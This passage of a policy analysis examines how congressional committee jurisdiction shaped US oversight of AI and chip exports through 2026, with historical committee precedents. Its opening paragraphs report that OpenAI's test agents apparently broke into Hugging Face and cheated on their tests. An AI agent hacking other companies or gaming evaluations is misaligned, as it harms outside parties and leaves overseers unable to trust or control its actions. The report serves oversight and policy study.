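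Hawley had good reason to want more than that report, which contained redactions. Researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI and published their own assessment, but it mainly covered July 7 to 13. Hawley wrote that they could not query the internal model involved in 95 percent of the attack activity. They also did not establish when OpenAI learned what its agents were doing, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026).

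That last point was central to his accusation that OpenAI had recklessly let the tests continue. According to a letter from ten House members, described in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, OpenAI said it did not learn for about a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's statement and at least part of Hawley's accusation could both be true, because staff could have seen agents cheating on the tests before they discovered the break-in. Internal messages and logs could help settle the matter.

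Hawley held a hearing on September 30. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined his invitation. The subcommittee heard from Painter and other outside experts, including Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. They could explain the incident and its risks but could not testify about decisions inside the company. It is unclear whether OpenAI met the October 1 deadline or whether Hawley sought a subpoena.

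The House Homeland Security Committee was already in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, which had given its staff separate classified briefings in April on the cyber risks of their new models, according to News' *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (2026). In late July, however, the committee announced the next step in a different inquiry, run jointly with the China select committee, into American companies' use of Chinese AI models. The announcement did not mention Hugging Face, though this and other committees may have questioned OpenAI privately.

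California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used compulsory powers to subpoena OpenAI as part of a wider inquiry into incidents involving its models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

### Whether overlap helped

The chip inquiry moved faster once it became a scandal. House leaders questioned Huang 33 days after the Times report, while Hawley's hearing came 71 days after OpenAI's disclosure. The August recess explains some of the difference. The comparison also makes the chip committees look faster than they were, because suspicions about Megaspeed and requests for licensing data went back to 2025.

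The committees also started with different access to evidence. Chipmakers need a licence for certain exports, so BIS had records that Congress could obtain and publish. OpenAI did not need a licence to run its test, so most of the evidence stayed with the company. Congress might have obtained that evidence with a subpoena, but not with another committee letter.

Overlapping jurisdiction makes it harder for one chair to end an inquiry. Crawford could withdraw his committee from the Huang interviews but could not cancel them. The closed House format, which Jeffries called obstruction, did not prevent a public Senate hearing two days later. Hawley could also pursue OpenAI while the House was away before the elections and Trump was calling fears about AI a "hoax".

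Repeated questioning helped when the settings differed. The House had time for detailed questions, and the Senate got a clearer public statement about smuggling. But the separate letters to OpenAI added little pressure, because the company could answer several by citing the same report.

As a result, nobody is responsible for putting together the whole account. Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, wanted FBI briefings before the House questioned Huang, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). Holding the briefings first would have made sense, but no single chair controlled both the interviews and the classified side of the inquiry. Disputes over jurisdiction often slow oversight as well as legislation, according to *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out of Jensen Huang* (Solender and Curi, 2026).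 This dispute changed who asked the questions, but the interviews took place on the planned dates.

### Plans for 2027

Democrats will control subpoenas in both chambers from January. Meeks, who is in line to chair Foreign Affairs, has promised to hold public hearings and bring in administration witnesses, according to CBS News' *House lawmakers release Jensen Huang transcript from interview with Nvidia CEO*. Himes says House Intelligence will pursue the export questions "next year and beyond". Senate Banking plans to question Lutnick, according to Fakti's *Jensen Huang Pressed in the Senate*.

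Jeffries has promised to investigate both Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Democrats also want to know why Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, who had briefly resigned in November. The senior Democrats on Energy and Commerce, Foreign Affairs, Judiciary, and Oversight wrote jointly to Trump about this on November 24 and asked for answers by December 8. If they keep working together as chairs, they could avoid some of the duplication so far.

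Lau and colleagues report that Democrats also plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A new AI panel could join that work if the House gave it subpoena power. In the meantime, members of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which intends to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction, assess the causes and inform Congress. The caucus is an informal group without subpoena power, so it will have to rely on companies' cooperation or ask a committee to issue a subpoena.

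## How much of the difference does jurisdiction explain?

The number of committees explains only a small part of why chip bills have advanced further than frontier safety bills. Most frontier safety bills stalled before a second committee could block them, and Congress has passed bills shared by several committees when party leaders and the president wanted them. Jurisdiction matters more through its effect on which chair can hold a bill back. It has delayed both chip and frontier safety bills and probably changed the contents of some.

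### What the claim predicts

The simplest version of the argument is that chip bills go further because fewer committees have to approve them. This looks plausible in the House, where Foreign Affairs could approve the AI OVERWATCH Act on its own, while as many as eight committees could have claimed part of the Great American AI Act.

If the number of committees were the main cause, the gap should mostly disappear in the Senate, where nearly every bill goes to one committee. It did at the committee stage, where Senate Commerce has not acted on the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill and there is no sign that Senate Banking marked up any of the chip bills. The gap opened because supporters of the chip bills bypassed Banking by using the defence bill. By July 2026 Senator Jim Banks had secured a place for the AI OVERWATCH Act in the Senate's version, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH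 Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

That route gave more committees a say. The leaders of both Armed Services committees had to accept the chip bills, as did Tim Scott, the chair of Senate Banking. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill needed only Senate Commerce to report it to reach the Senate calendar, but the committee didn't do so.

The ENFORCE Act, which would have let the president control exports of dangerous AI models, is a closer test of whether the choice of committee matters. House Foreign Affairs approved it overwhelmingly in 2024, though it later lapsed. No Senate committee is known to have voted on a frontier licensing bill, so sending a bill about a similar danger to a different committee may have helped. But the ENFORCE Act also treated the danger as a matter of foreign access, and that may explain the approval as much as the choice of committee does.

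Several other measures help to separate the possible causes:

| Measure | Committees most involved | Result by December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | House Foreign Affairs; Senate Banking | Negotiators accepted it for the fiscal 2027 NDAA |
| Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill | Senate Commerce | No known markup |
| FRONTIER Act | House Energy and Commerce; House Science | No known hearing |
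| Limits on investment in Chinese technology | House Financial Services; House Foreign Affairs | Left out of the NDAA in 2023; became law in December 2025 |
| Ban on enforcing state AI laws | House Energy and Commerce; Senate Commerce | Senate removed it by 99 to 1 in July 2025 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | House Energy and Commerce; Senate Commerce | Became law in May 2025 |
| Permitting law | Senate Environment and Public Works; Senate Energy and Natural Resources | Became law in December 2026 |

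### What studies of shared bills found

Krutz and Cullison (2008), in *Multiple Referral and U.S. House Legislative Success in the 1990s*, followed 2,649 House bills introduced from 1991 to 1998 on agriculture, education, the environment, health care and telecommunications. About a third of the bills went to more than one committee.

| Stage reached | Bills sent to one committee | Bills sent to several |
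|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 13.3% | 16.5% |
| Reported by a committee | About 10% | About 8% |
| Became law | 3.6% | 1.8% |

A shared bill was more likely to get a hearing, presumably because more chairs could choose to hold one, but it was half as likely to become law. The biggest obstacle was the House floor. Among bills that a committee had reported, sharing lowered the chance of passing the House by about 33 percentage points, after allowing for the sponsor's party and seniority and for the number and party mix of cosponsors. Once a bill had passed the House, sharing made no difference to whether it became law.

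From 1991 to 1994, sharing a bill among committees lowered its chance of being reported after a hearing by up to 26 percentage points. That disadvantage was gone in 1995 to 1998, after the new Republican majority required the Speaker to name a primary committee. The House still names one for almost all shared bills, so the later period is the better guide to AI legislation, though its samples are small, with 160 bills at the committee stage and 99 on the floor.

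The study also counted a bill as reported even if only one of its committees had reported it. Some bills that then failed to pass the House may have been waiting for another committee, so the floor figures could partly reflect obstruction by committees.

These findings don't prove that the extra committees caused bills to fail. A bill that affects many industries will attract more referrals and probably more opponents, and the study did not directly measure how complex or controversial each bill was. In 1988, the political scientists Roger Davidson, Walter Oleszek and Thomas Kephart blamed the lower success rate of shared bills on this complexity. In 1993, Garry Young and Joseph Cooper put more weight on the extra opportunities to block a bill. Krutz and Cullison's results fit both explanations.

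The study is also a poor guide to a bill with eight committees, because about 86 percent of the shared bills it examined went to two or three. The number of committees predicted a bill's progress no better than whether the bill went to more than one.

Having a sponsor in the majority party raised a bill's chance of getting a hearing by about 33 percentage points, compared with 5 for being shared among committees. Greg Casar was in the House minority when he introduced the ban on superintelligence, so it had poor prospects however many committees received it. Jay Obernolte was in the majority when he introduced the FRONTIER Act, so his party can't explain why it got no hearing.

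A better test would compare how the same proposal fares when it goes to different numbers of committees. The Great American AI Act came close to providing one when it was split, which reduced the committees responsible for its frontier rules from as many as eight to two. The rules still got no known hearing. They had only a few months, and one bill can't settle the question, but if fewer committees simply meant more progress, the rules should have advanced further.

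Naming a primary committee may also have made the other committees less active. Lewallen argues in *Committees and the Decline of Lawmaking in Congress* that party leaders' greater control over the agenda has led committees to spend less time on legislation. He told the Niskanen Center that committees sharing a bill used to hold hearings on it to show that they should lead later negotiations. Now that they know in advance which committee will lead, they have less reason to compete.

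If Lewallen is right, overlapping jurisdiction once helped bills advance. His argument is compatible with the 1990s results because Krutz and Cullison compared shared bills with other bills, while he explains a decline in legislative work across committees. The argument could also help explain why the Science Committee did not take up the FRONTIER Act while Energy and Commerce waited, though his evidence concerns long-term trends rather than particular bills.

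### How two committees delayed limits on investment in China

The best example of a jurisdictional dispute holding up a China measure concerns outbound investment, or American investment in foreign companies. In 2023 the Senate voted 91 to 6 to add a provision to its fiscal 2024 NDAA requiring companies to notify the government of certain investments in China and some other countries, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Patrick McHenry Pens Opposition To NDAA Provision Regulating Outbound Investment In China*.

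Patrick McHenry, the Republican chair of House Financial Services, opposed it. On November 29 he and six subcommittee chairs wrote to the leaders of the Armed Services committees. The letter (House Financial Services Committee, 2023) asserted the committee's jurisdiction over the provision but mostly argued about policy. The chairs said American investors gained influence and information by sitting on Chinese companies' boards, and they preferred sanctions on named companies with military ties, which their committee had already approved unanimously.

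The House Foreign Affairs Committee wanted to go further than the Senate. H.R. 6349, a bill from its chair, Michael McCaul, would have restricted some investments rather than only requiring companies to report them. McCaul defended the bill in the committee's *Chairman McCaul Delivers Remarks Restricting Outbound U.S. Investment into Chinese Companies*. The committee approved it unanimously on the same day as McHenry's letter.

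Speaker Mike Johnson kept the Senate provision out of the defence bill and told the chairs and other senior Republicans to settle their differences early in 2024, according to Bloomberg's *House Speaker Johnson Drops China Investment Curbs From Defense Bill* (2023). McHenry prevailed, but his committee's cryptocurrency bills were expected to be left out too. Oleszek describes the Speaker as well placed to mediate such disputes, but leaving the measure out was the quickest way to finish the defence bill.

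The disagreement continued after the bill's deadline. SIFMA's *Examining the Flow of U.S. Money into China's Military Might* (2024), a securities industry group's summary of a January 2024 Foreign Affairs hearing, reports that members of both parties supported limits on whole sectors. It names four Republicans who preferred sanctions on particular companies: French Hill, Andy Barr, Bill Huizenga and Warren Davidson. All four had signed McHenry's letter. This suggests that the split followed the committees' different approaches, though members may also have joined Financial Services because they already held these views.

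The Treasury Department meanwhile regulated outbound investment under an order from President Biden. McHenry criticised the final rule in October 2024, in the House Financial Services Committee's *McHenry Statement on Treasury's Outbound Investment Final Rule* (2024). The rule took effect in January 2025, the month he left Congress.

Barr, who had signed the 2023 letter, then sponsored a House bill that matched the Senate's new language. Shortly before Congress finished the fiscal 2026 NDAA, the provision's inclusion was still uncertain, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Congress Could Hand Beijing A Win As China Investment Crackdown Falters*. Barr blamed a government shutdown for disrupting the Financial Services Committee's plans. But the final NDAA included the provision, and President Trump signed it into law on December 18, 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *President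 Trump Signs COINS Act Codifying and Expanding Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026).

Congress therefore took about two more years to pass the measure after a nearly unanimous Senate vote. Jurisdiction allowed McHenry to stop it even though he had no vote in the Senate and no control over the Armed Services committees. *Defeat on outward-bound investment legislation shows significant change in the party*, a commentary from the conservative think tank American Compass, notes that such opposition from a Republican chair would traditionally have ended the matter.

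The later success suggests that the views of chairs and senior members mattered more than jurisdiction. The same House committees still had an interest in the subject, but Financial Services had a different chair and Barr supported the new bill. The House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Victories Pass the House In the NDAA* (2025) credits Barr, Johnson and Brian Mast, the new Foreign Affairs chair, among others. A working Treasury programme may also have made the law easier to accept, so the change of chair may not fully explain the success.

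### Domestic bills that became law

The TAKE IT DOWN Act shows that the two commerce committees can move AI legislation quickly. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar sponsored the bill, which the Senate passed without objection in February 2025. The House passed it by 409 to 2 in April, and Trump signed it in May.

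Cruz and Brett Guthrie chaired the Senate and House commerce committees at the time, as they did when the frontier bills stalled, so their committees were capable of putting new duties on technology companies. But these duties applied to platforms that host images, not to the training or testing of frontier models. Members also widely agreed about the harm. Roll Call reported that in January 2026 the Senate passed another bill on the subject by voice vote, this one to let victims sue.

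The permitting law of December 2026 is better evidence about what happens when committees share a bill, because committees had to agree on it. The chairs and senior minority members of two Senate committees negotiated it throughout the two-year Congress, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026). The Senate passed it by 63 to 32 on November 19, and the House passed it on December 1.

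The law speeds up approval of energy and infrastructure projects. It also requires new data centres to plan to pay for any increase in electricity demand or build their own supply, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. Sharing the work may have slowed the negotiations, but the bill still passed. Trump strongly supported it, and House leaders brought it to the floor under a rule that allowed no amendments. The FRONTIER Act had no comparable support.

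### The votes on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Energy and Commerce Committee had written the provision, and Cruz backed a revised version in the Senate. The bill needed only a simple majority there instead of 60 votes. But on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

The ban failed on the floor, after the committees had finished their work on it, even though both commerce chairs supported it. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted to remove the ban once its defeat was clear.

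The original provision offered no federal rules to replace the state laws. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, compared it with how Congress had handled earlier technologies and found that Congress usually sets a federal rule when it overrides state laws. Congress is most likely to act when people who want regulation can make a deal with companies that would rather face one federal rule than many state rules. For example, carmakers asked for national emissions standards after other states began to consider following California.

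The FRONTIER Act attempted a deal of this kind, but its terms were hard to agree on. Roll Call reported that the American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group focused on AI safety, opposed the limits on state laws in the June draft that preceded it. Ted Lieu, a leader of the House Democrats' AI commission, said that a bill needed real agreement among members and organisations. Republicans were divided too, and in December 2025 their split kept another ban on state AI laws out of the NDAA, according to *AI regulation delays plague Congress* (Everett, 2025).

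Trump then tried to limit state laws without Congress. An executive order that month created a task force to challenge them in court. The White House released a legislative framework in March 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement in July. None of these is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

Preemption is therefore one of the strongest explanations for the FRONTIER Act's trouble. It also helps explain why chip bills have fared differently, since states don't license exports and so a chip bill can avoid the issue. But it explains less about the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which would require federal testing and doesn't depend on a deal over state laws. That bill also stalled, under a chair whose own proposal would have relaxed federal rules.

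### The White House and the chip industry

The fiscal 2026 NDAA allows a useful comparison, because negotiators dealt with three disputed technology measures at about the same time:

- They included the limits on investment in China.
- They left out the GAIN AI Act on chip sales, which the White House and Nvidia opposed.
- They left out the ban on state AI laws, which Trump wanted.

The president had more influence when he wanted to remove a provision than when he wanted to add one that divided his own party. Removing a provision may be easier than adding one in these negotiations generally, because adding one requires the consent of several leaders, while one determined opponent can put a provision at risk.

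White House opposition is a good explanation for the failure of the GAIN AI Act. The Senate had already passed the measure, so it had cleared the usual obstacle of a Senate committee. A year later the administration helped revise the AI OVERWATCH Act, and negotiators accepted it. The same committees were responsible for export controls in both years.

White House opposition was less effective in committee. House Foreign Affairs approved the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026 while the White House AI adviser was criticising it. The administration has also been sceptical of strict rules for AI developers, so for much of this period it resisted both the chip bills and the bills to regulate developers. Its change of position can help explain why the chip bills moved in late 2026, but not why they had already gone further in the House.

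Nvidia's situation changed at about the same time. By November it had stopped selling H200 chips in China and had told investors to expect no revenue there, according to Eastland, although it had earned $2.4 billion in the region from less advanced chips in the latest quarter. A new restriction therefore threatened less of its expected income than it would have a year earlier. The scandal over Jensen Huang, its chief executive, had also made the company less welcome in Congress. These changes came too close together to measure the effect of each.

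Technology companies disagree about chip exports, which complicates explanations based on industry lobbying. Khawam points out that chipmakers profit from sales to China, while American AI developers compete with the Chinese companies that buy the chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The chip bills therefore had some support within the technology industry.

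No group of companies would gain as obviously from frontier licensing, although large developers might benefit if compliance costs kept out smaller rivals. Lobbying could be one reason the licensing bills stalled, but its effect is harder to show than for the GAIN AI Act.

### How much agreement there is about China

Votes on China measures have been lopsided, including those on investment reporting in the Senate and on the AI OVERWATCH Act in the House Foreign Affairs Committee. House leaders of both parties also backed the chip restrictions in the latest defence bill.

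Members of Congress who agreed that China is a rival still disagreed about what to do. McHenry and McCaul each presented their own proposals as tougher on China. Cruz and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, drew almost opposite lessons for American technology companies. Khawam says the Trump administration upended an earlier consensus on chip exports by deciding that the US would benefit from selling the chips.

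Domestic AI bills have also won lopsided votes, including the Science Committee's bill on CAISI and the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Agreement on a remedy therefore predicts a bill's progress better than whether its subject is foreign or domestic. Chip bills have an advantage because members have had years to settle on export licences as the remedy. Members still disagree about whether the government should license frontier models, test them or mainly require disclosure.

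Chip bills also build on an existing system in which BIS issues licences and employs people to enforce them. The investment law put an existing Treasury programme into statute and expanded it. Frontier licensing would require new powers and possibly a new agency, which gives opponents more to object to. This difference would remain even if the same committee handled both subjects.

Public pressure could explain some of the timing. Adler and Wilkerson argue in *Congress and the Politics of Problem Solving* that members address problems because voters may hold them responsible for conditions in the country, and that this best explains which issues Congress takes up and when it changes policy. Scott's decision fits this theory, since he agreed to the chip measures five weeks after the New York Times report about the former Megaspeed executive.

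But OpenAI's disclosure in July that its agents had broken into another company did not produce a vote on frontier safety. The difference may have been how ready the bills were. House Foreign Affairs had approved the AI OVERWATCH Act nine months before the chip scandal, while Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure and shortly before the August recess. Jurisdiction contributed by giving the chip bills to a committee whose chair had already chosen to prepare them, so they were available when other members became interested.

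Voters may now put more pressure on Congress over domestic AI. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate in November. Members can't tell from this poll which safety rules voters want, and concern about electricity bills could lead to very different legislation from concern about dangerous models.

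### Delay, changed content and defeat

Delay is the best-supported effect of jurisdiction. McHenry's opposition held up the investment limits, and Scott left the chip bills waiting for months before he agreed to their inclusion in the defence bill. Neither chair needed to persuade most members of Congress. A long enough delay can also defeat a bill, and Scott gave his approval only a month before the chip bills would have lapsed.

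Jurisdiction probably affects the content of bills too, but showing that a sponsor changed a provision because of a committee is harder. The sponsors of the Great American AI Act, for example, dropped its whistleblower protections, but they may not have done so to avoid another committee. Disputes between committees also do not always weaken a measure. The Senate's 2023 provision on investment in China only required notification, while the 2025 law put into statute a programme that also prohibits some transactions, as Covington's *FY26 NDAA Outbound Investment Provisions Overview* (2025) explains.

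There is much less evidence that frontier safety bills have failed because several committees had to agree. The main bills stalled in a single Senate committee or in the primary House committee. Jurisdiction gave the chairs of those committees the power to leave the bills off the agenda, but the number of other committees involved doesn't explain why they did so.

The new Congress will provide another test. If Maria Cantwell replaces Cruz as chair of Senate Commerce and the committee reports a compulsory testing bill with its jurisdiction unchanged, that would be good evidence that the chair and the majority party matter more than committee boundaries. If the bill then fails on the floor, the most likely reason would be continued disagreement about what it requires, since a second Senate committee would not normally have to approve it.

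## Would a committee on AI solve the problem?

A committee on AI would probably help Congress investigate AI companies, but it would do much less for legislation unless it could report bills to the floor. None of the senators who called for one in the autumn of 2026 clearly asked for that power. They did not ask for it to handle chip exports either, so bills on selling chips to China and bills on domestic AI policy would still go to different committees.

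### What the proposals would create

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the Senate's leaders on September 9 asking for a bipartisan select committee on AI from the start of the next Congress. *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, from his office, describes a panel with subpoena power that would hold hearings and recommend legislation. Its subjects would include national security, jobs, elections, children's safety and AI's energy use. Standing committees would then have to take up the recommendations.

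By November Gallego seemed to want something stronger. He said in an interview that a single select committee could write laws within six months, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Gallego Calls for Ban on Self-Learning AI, Pre-Release Safety Tests* (2026). A select committee could draft bills without special authority, but it would need the power to report them, or the help of several other chairs, to send them to the floor. Gallego also wanted to keep the best American chips out of China, but he presented this as a first step towards an arms control agreement, not as work for the committee.

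Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, made a similar request on September 24. The committee he proposed would hold hearings, develop recommendations and coordinate the Senate's work on AI, according to MeriTalk's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026). He wrote that it would "complement, not displace" the existing committees. Luján thought task forces and caucuses had helped members learn about AI but could not replace a lasting institution with its own expertise. His letter does not set out the committee's membership or jurisdiction, according to the article.

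In November the idea became part of the contest to lead Senate Democrats. Colorado's John Hickenlooper (2026) wrote to both candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, that the Senate should consider a select committee with the "power and resources" to keep up with AI. He did not say whether the committee should be able to issue subpoenas or report bills. He also argued that it would help voters see Democrats as the party to trust on AI, an argument unlikely to attract Republican support.

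Van Hollen told reporters that he supported the idea and that "we need a joint committee", according to WFTV. A joint committee would include House members, whereas Hickenlooper had proposed a Senate-only committee. Van Hollen may have been using the term loosely.

Ted Lieu and Bill Foster met Hakeem Jeffries in early September to discuss a select committee if Democrats won the House majority, according to people familiar with the meeting who spoke to the Wall Street Journal for a story carried by Hindustan Times.

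| Proposal | Could it report bills? | Could it issue subpoenas? | Would it cover chip exports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallego: Senate select committee | His September request was for recommendations | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Luján: Senate select committee | Recommendations and coordination | Not specified | Not specified |
| Hickenlooper: Senate select committee | Not specified | Not specified | Not mentioned |
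| Van Hollen: joint committee | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| House Democrats: House select committee | No public decision | No public decision | No public decision |

*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues for a panel of members from both chambers. The paper describes automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones, as an urgent threat. Congress would have to decide whether the panel could consider bills, as the temporary deficit committee of 2011 could. A panel on automated research would have good reason to study chips, because the research needs a great deal of computing power. Export bills would still go to House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking unless the chambers decided otherwise.

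Including chip exports would make a new committee more useful but harder to create. An investigative panel could question Nvidia about smuggling and OpenAI about its agents without taking any bills from another committee. But if it could also send chip bills to the floor, it would take those bills from Senate Banking just as Elizabeth Warren was about to become its chair.

### Who objects, and why

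Ted Cruz, who chairs Senate Commerce until January, told reporters that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". He was open to some legislation, and said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see which topics the new panel would cover. Bernie Sanders, in line to chair the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, did not endorse it either. He has proposed the strictest AI bill in Congress, so his caution probably doesn't come from reluctance to regulate.

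In the House, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against an AI panel to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues, who don't name the leaders. Zoe Lofgren, poised to chair the Science Committee, listed AI as one of her three legislative priorities in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. That gives her a reason to keep AI under her committee, but it isn't evidence that she joined the lobbying.

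Chairs of existing committees have an obvious interest in protecting their jurisdiction, but they also have a reasonable argument against a committee on AI. The HELP Committee knows how employers hire, and Banking knows how lenders assess borrowers. A committee on AI would have to learn these subjects or leave them to others. If its jurisdiction covered every use of AI, it could claim part of almost any bill as the technology spread, and Congress would have one more overlapping committee. Limiting its jurisdiction to frontier models would avoid much of this overlap, though members would still have to agree on which models qualified.

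When Schumer won the leadership vote on December 1, he had not said whether he supported a new committee. His spokeswoman had said in November that he was working with the incoming committee heads on an AI agenda, which suggests he would rather work through them. Jeffries had declined in October to rule out a House panel. AP reported on December 4 that lawmakers still had not decided whether to create a Senate committee.

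Jeffries could get a committee more easily than Schumer could. When the new Congress meets in January, the House will adopt a rules package, which needs only a simple majority. National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) predicts that the package will reflect decisions about select committees. In the Senate, a contested resolution to create a committee would need 60 votes to end debate, so the 56 Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Both chambers would have to agree to a joint committee, but they could create one by concurrent resolution, which doesn't need the president's signature.

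### Atomic energy: one committee with full control

Congress once gave a single committee broad control over a new and dangerous technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber. Bills that mainly concerned atomic energy went to this committee, which could report them to both the House and the Senate. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the programme, had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed".

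The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had jurisdiction over both foreign and domestic matters. In 1954 it wrote the law that let private companies own reactors under federal licences. The same law required the president to submit agreements on nuclear cooperation with other countries to the committee for 30 days before they took effect. An AI committee with similar powers could write rules for licensing frontier models and also review chip sales to China.

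The joint committee used its knowledge to challenge the commission. In 1956 the commission approved construction of a reactor near Detroit even though its own safety advisers had doubts. The committee's chair, Clinton Anderson, objected. The next year Congress gave the advisers permanent legal status and made their reports on reactor licences public. A committee with less access might have learned of the disagreement too late.

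But the committee also promoted the industry. The 1957 law that strengthened the safety advisers also limited how much reactor owners would have to pay after an accident. The political scientists Baumgartner and Jones treat nuclear power as an example of a small group controlling a policy. Critics of reactor safety struggled to get the committee to listen and gained influence in the 1970s by turning to courts, state governments and other congressional committees.

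Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1977 and divided its work. In the House, nuclear exports went to what is now the Foreign Affairs Committee, which is why that committee's listed jurisdiction over export controls mentions nuclear technology. Domestic reactors and research went to other committees. Congress thus divided nuclear policy much as it now divides AI policy.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy shows that Congress can put foreign and domestic policy on a technology under one panel and pass important laws that way. But it began with unusual advantages. The government owned almost the whole nuclear programme in 1946, and few existing committees had an established claim to it. Private companies build today's AI models, and the committees that would have to give up jurisdiction have been working on AI for years.

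### Homeland security: a new committee with gaps

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress combined 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security. The commission that investigated the attacks reported in 2004 that the department's leaders appeared before 88 committees and subcommittees. It recommended a single main committee in each chamber to oversee homeland security.

In October 2004, the Senate gave oversight of the Department of Homeland Security to its Governmental Affairs Committee and renamed the committee, but let other committees keep jurisdiction over large parts of the department. Commerce kept the Coast Guard and airport security, and Judiciary kept immigration. The House made its Homeland Security Committee permanent in 2005, but other committees kept important subjects, including immigration policy and customs revenue.

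The number of panels overseeing the department did not fall. Ten years after their report, the former commissioners counted 92 committees and subcommittees. The House committee did gain authority over the department's organisation and several of its main functions, but it often had to bargain with the chairs of other committees over legislation.

In 2017 several House chairs agreed on how to handle a bill reauthorising the Department of Homeland Security, and the House passed it by 386 to 41. Their agreement was enough to get a broad bill through the House despite divided jurisdiction, but it could not bind the Senate, which did not pass the bill.

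An AI committee could easily end up in the same position. If its founders won over reluctant chairs by letting each keep some jurisdiction over AI, the committee would have a broad title but limited control over bills. Luján's promise not to displace other committees makes his proposal easier to accept, but it also limits what the panel could change.

### Climate: hearings without bills

The House created a select committee on energy independence and global warming in 2007. John Dingell, then chair of Energy and Commerce, said such panels were as useful as "feathers on a fish", and Speaker Nancy Pelosi agreed that the committee would not write legislation. It could still investigate, and in 2008 it subpoenaed the Environmental Protection Agency for documents on greenhouse gases. The number and variety of hearings that Lewallen documented suggest that Dingell underestimated the committee.

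The select committee's chair, Ed Markey, also sat on Energy and Commerce. In 2009 he led a subcommittee there and sponsored a climate bill with Henry Waxman, who had replaced Dingell as chair of the full committee. The House passed the bill 219 to 212, but the Senate never voted on it. Waxman's victory over Dingell probably mattered more to the bill than the select committee did, because it put a supporter in charge of the committee that had to report it.

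Republicans closed the panel after they won the House, and Democrats created another in 2019. Frank Pallone, who was about to chair Energy and Commerce and is now its senior Democrat again, had argued that the House didn't need one. The new climate panel couldn't report bills or issue subpoenas on its own. In 2020 it published a plan of more than 500 pages, and by its own count hundreds of its recommendations later became law. Many of them were already in bills before other committees, so the count doesn't show how many would have failed without the panel. Republicans closed this panel too in 2023.

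Most of the AI proposals resemble these climate committees, whose experience suggests that members of an AI panel should also sit on the committees that receive the main bills. Hickenlooper and Luján both sit on Senate Commerce and could take a select committee's findings there. The climate committees' experience also suggests that a panel identified with one party may not last long enough to build much expertise. Gallego's insistence on bipartisan leadership might help an AI panel last longer, provided Republicans wanted to take part.

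### Cybersecurity and a possible middle course

In its 2020 report, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a group of legislators, officials and outside experts that Congress set up in 2018, recommended a cybersecurity committee in each chamber. These committees would have had the power to write legislation, but military and intelligence operations would have stayed with the committees that already handled them. Congress adopted many of the commission's other ideas, including a national cyber director in the White House, but never created the two committees.

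Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher led the commission. King later became a sponsor of Romney's bill to test frontier models, and in 2023 Gallagher became the first chair of the House select committee on China. House leaders were evidently more willing to create a panel that did not take power over bills away from existing committees. Cybersecurity is probably the closest precedent for AI, because it also affects many industries and already had committees working on it.

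The Senate Intelligence Committee shows how a select committee can report bills without excluding other committees that share its subject. The Senate created it in 1976 and reserved seats on it for members of Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary. A standing committee with a claim to part of an intelligence bill can ask to consider that part, but must finish within a short time.

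A Senate AI committee could reserve seats for members of Commerce, Judiciary, Banking, and Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. Members who had heard evidence about dangerous models in different committees could then vote on the same bill. This would fix a problem with the earlier licensing and testing proposals, whose sponsors mostly sat outside the committee that received them. The Senate could also give the new committee jurisdiction over chip exports and entitle Banking to a short review.

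Even this design would give one chair control of the agenda. If that chair opposed new duties for AI companies, supporters of a testing bill might be worse off than they are now, because they would have fewer other committees to try. The design also would not settle members' disagreement over state laws, which did the most to hold up the FRONTIER Act.

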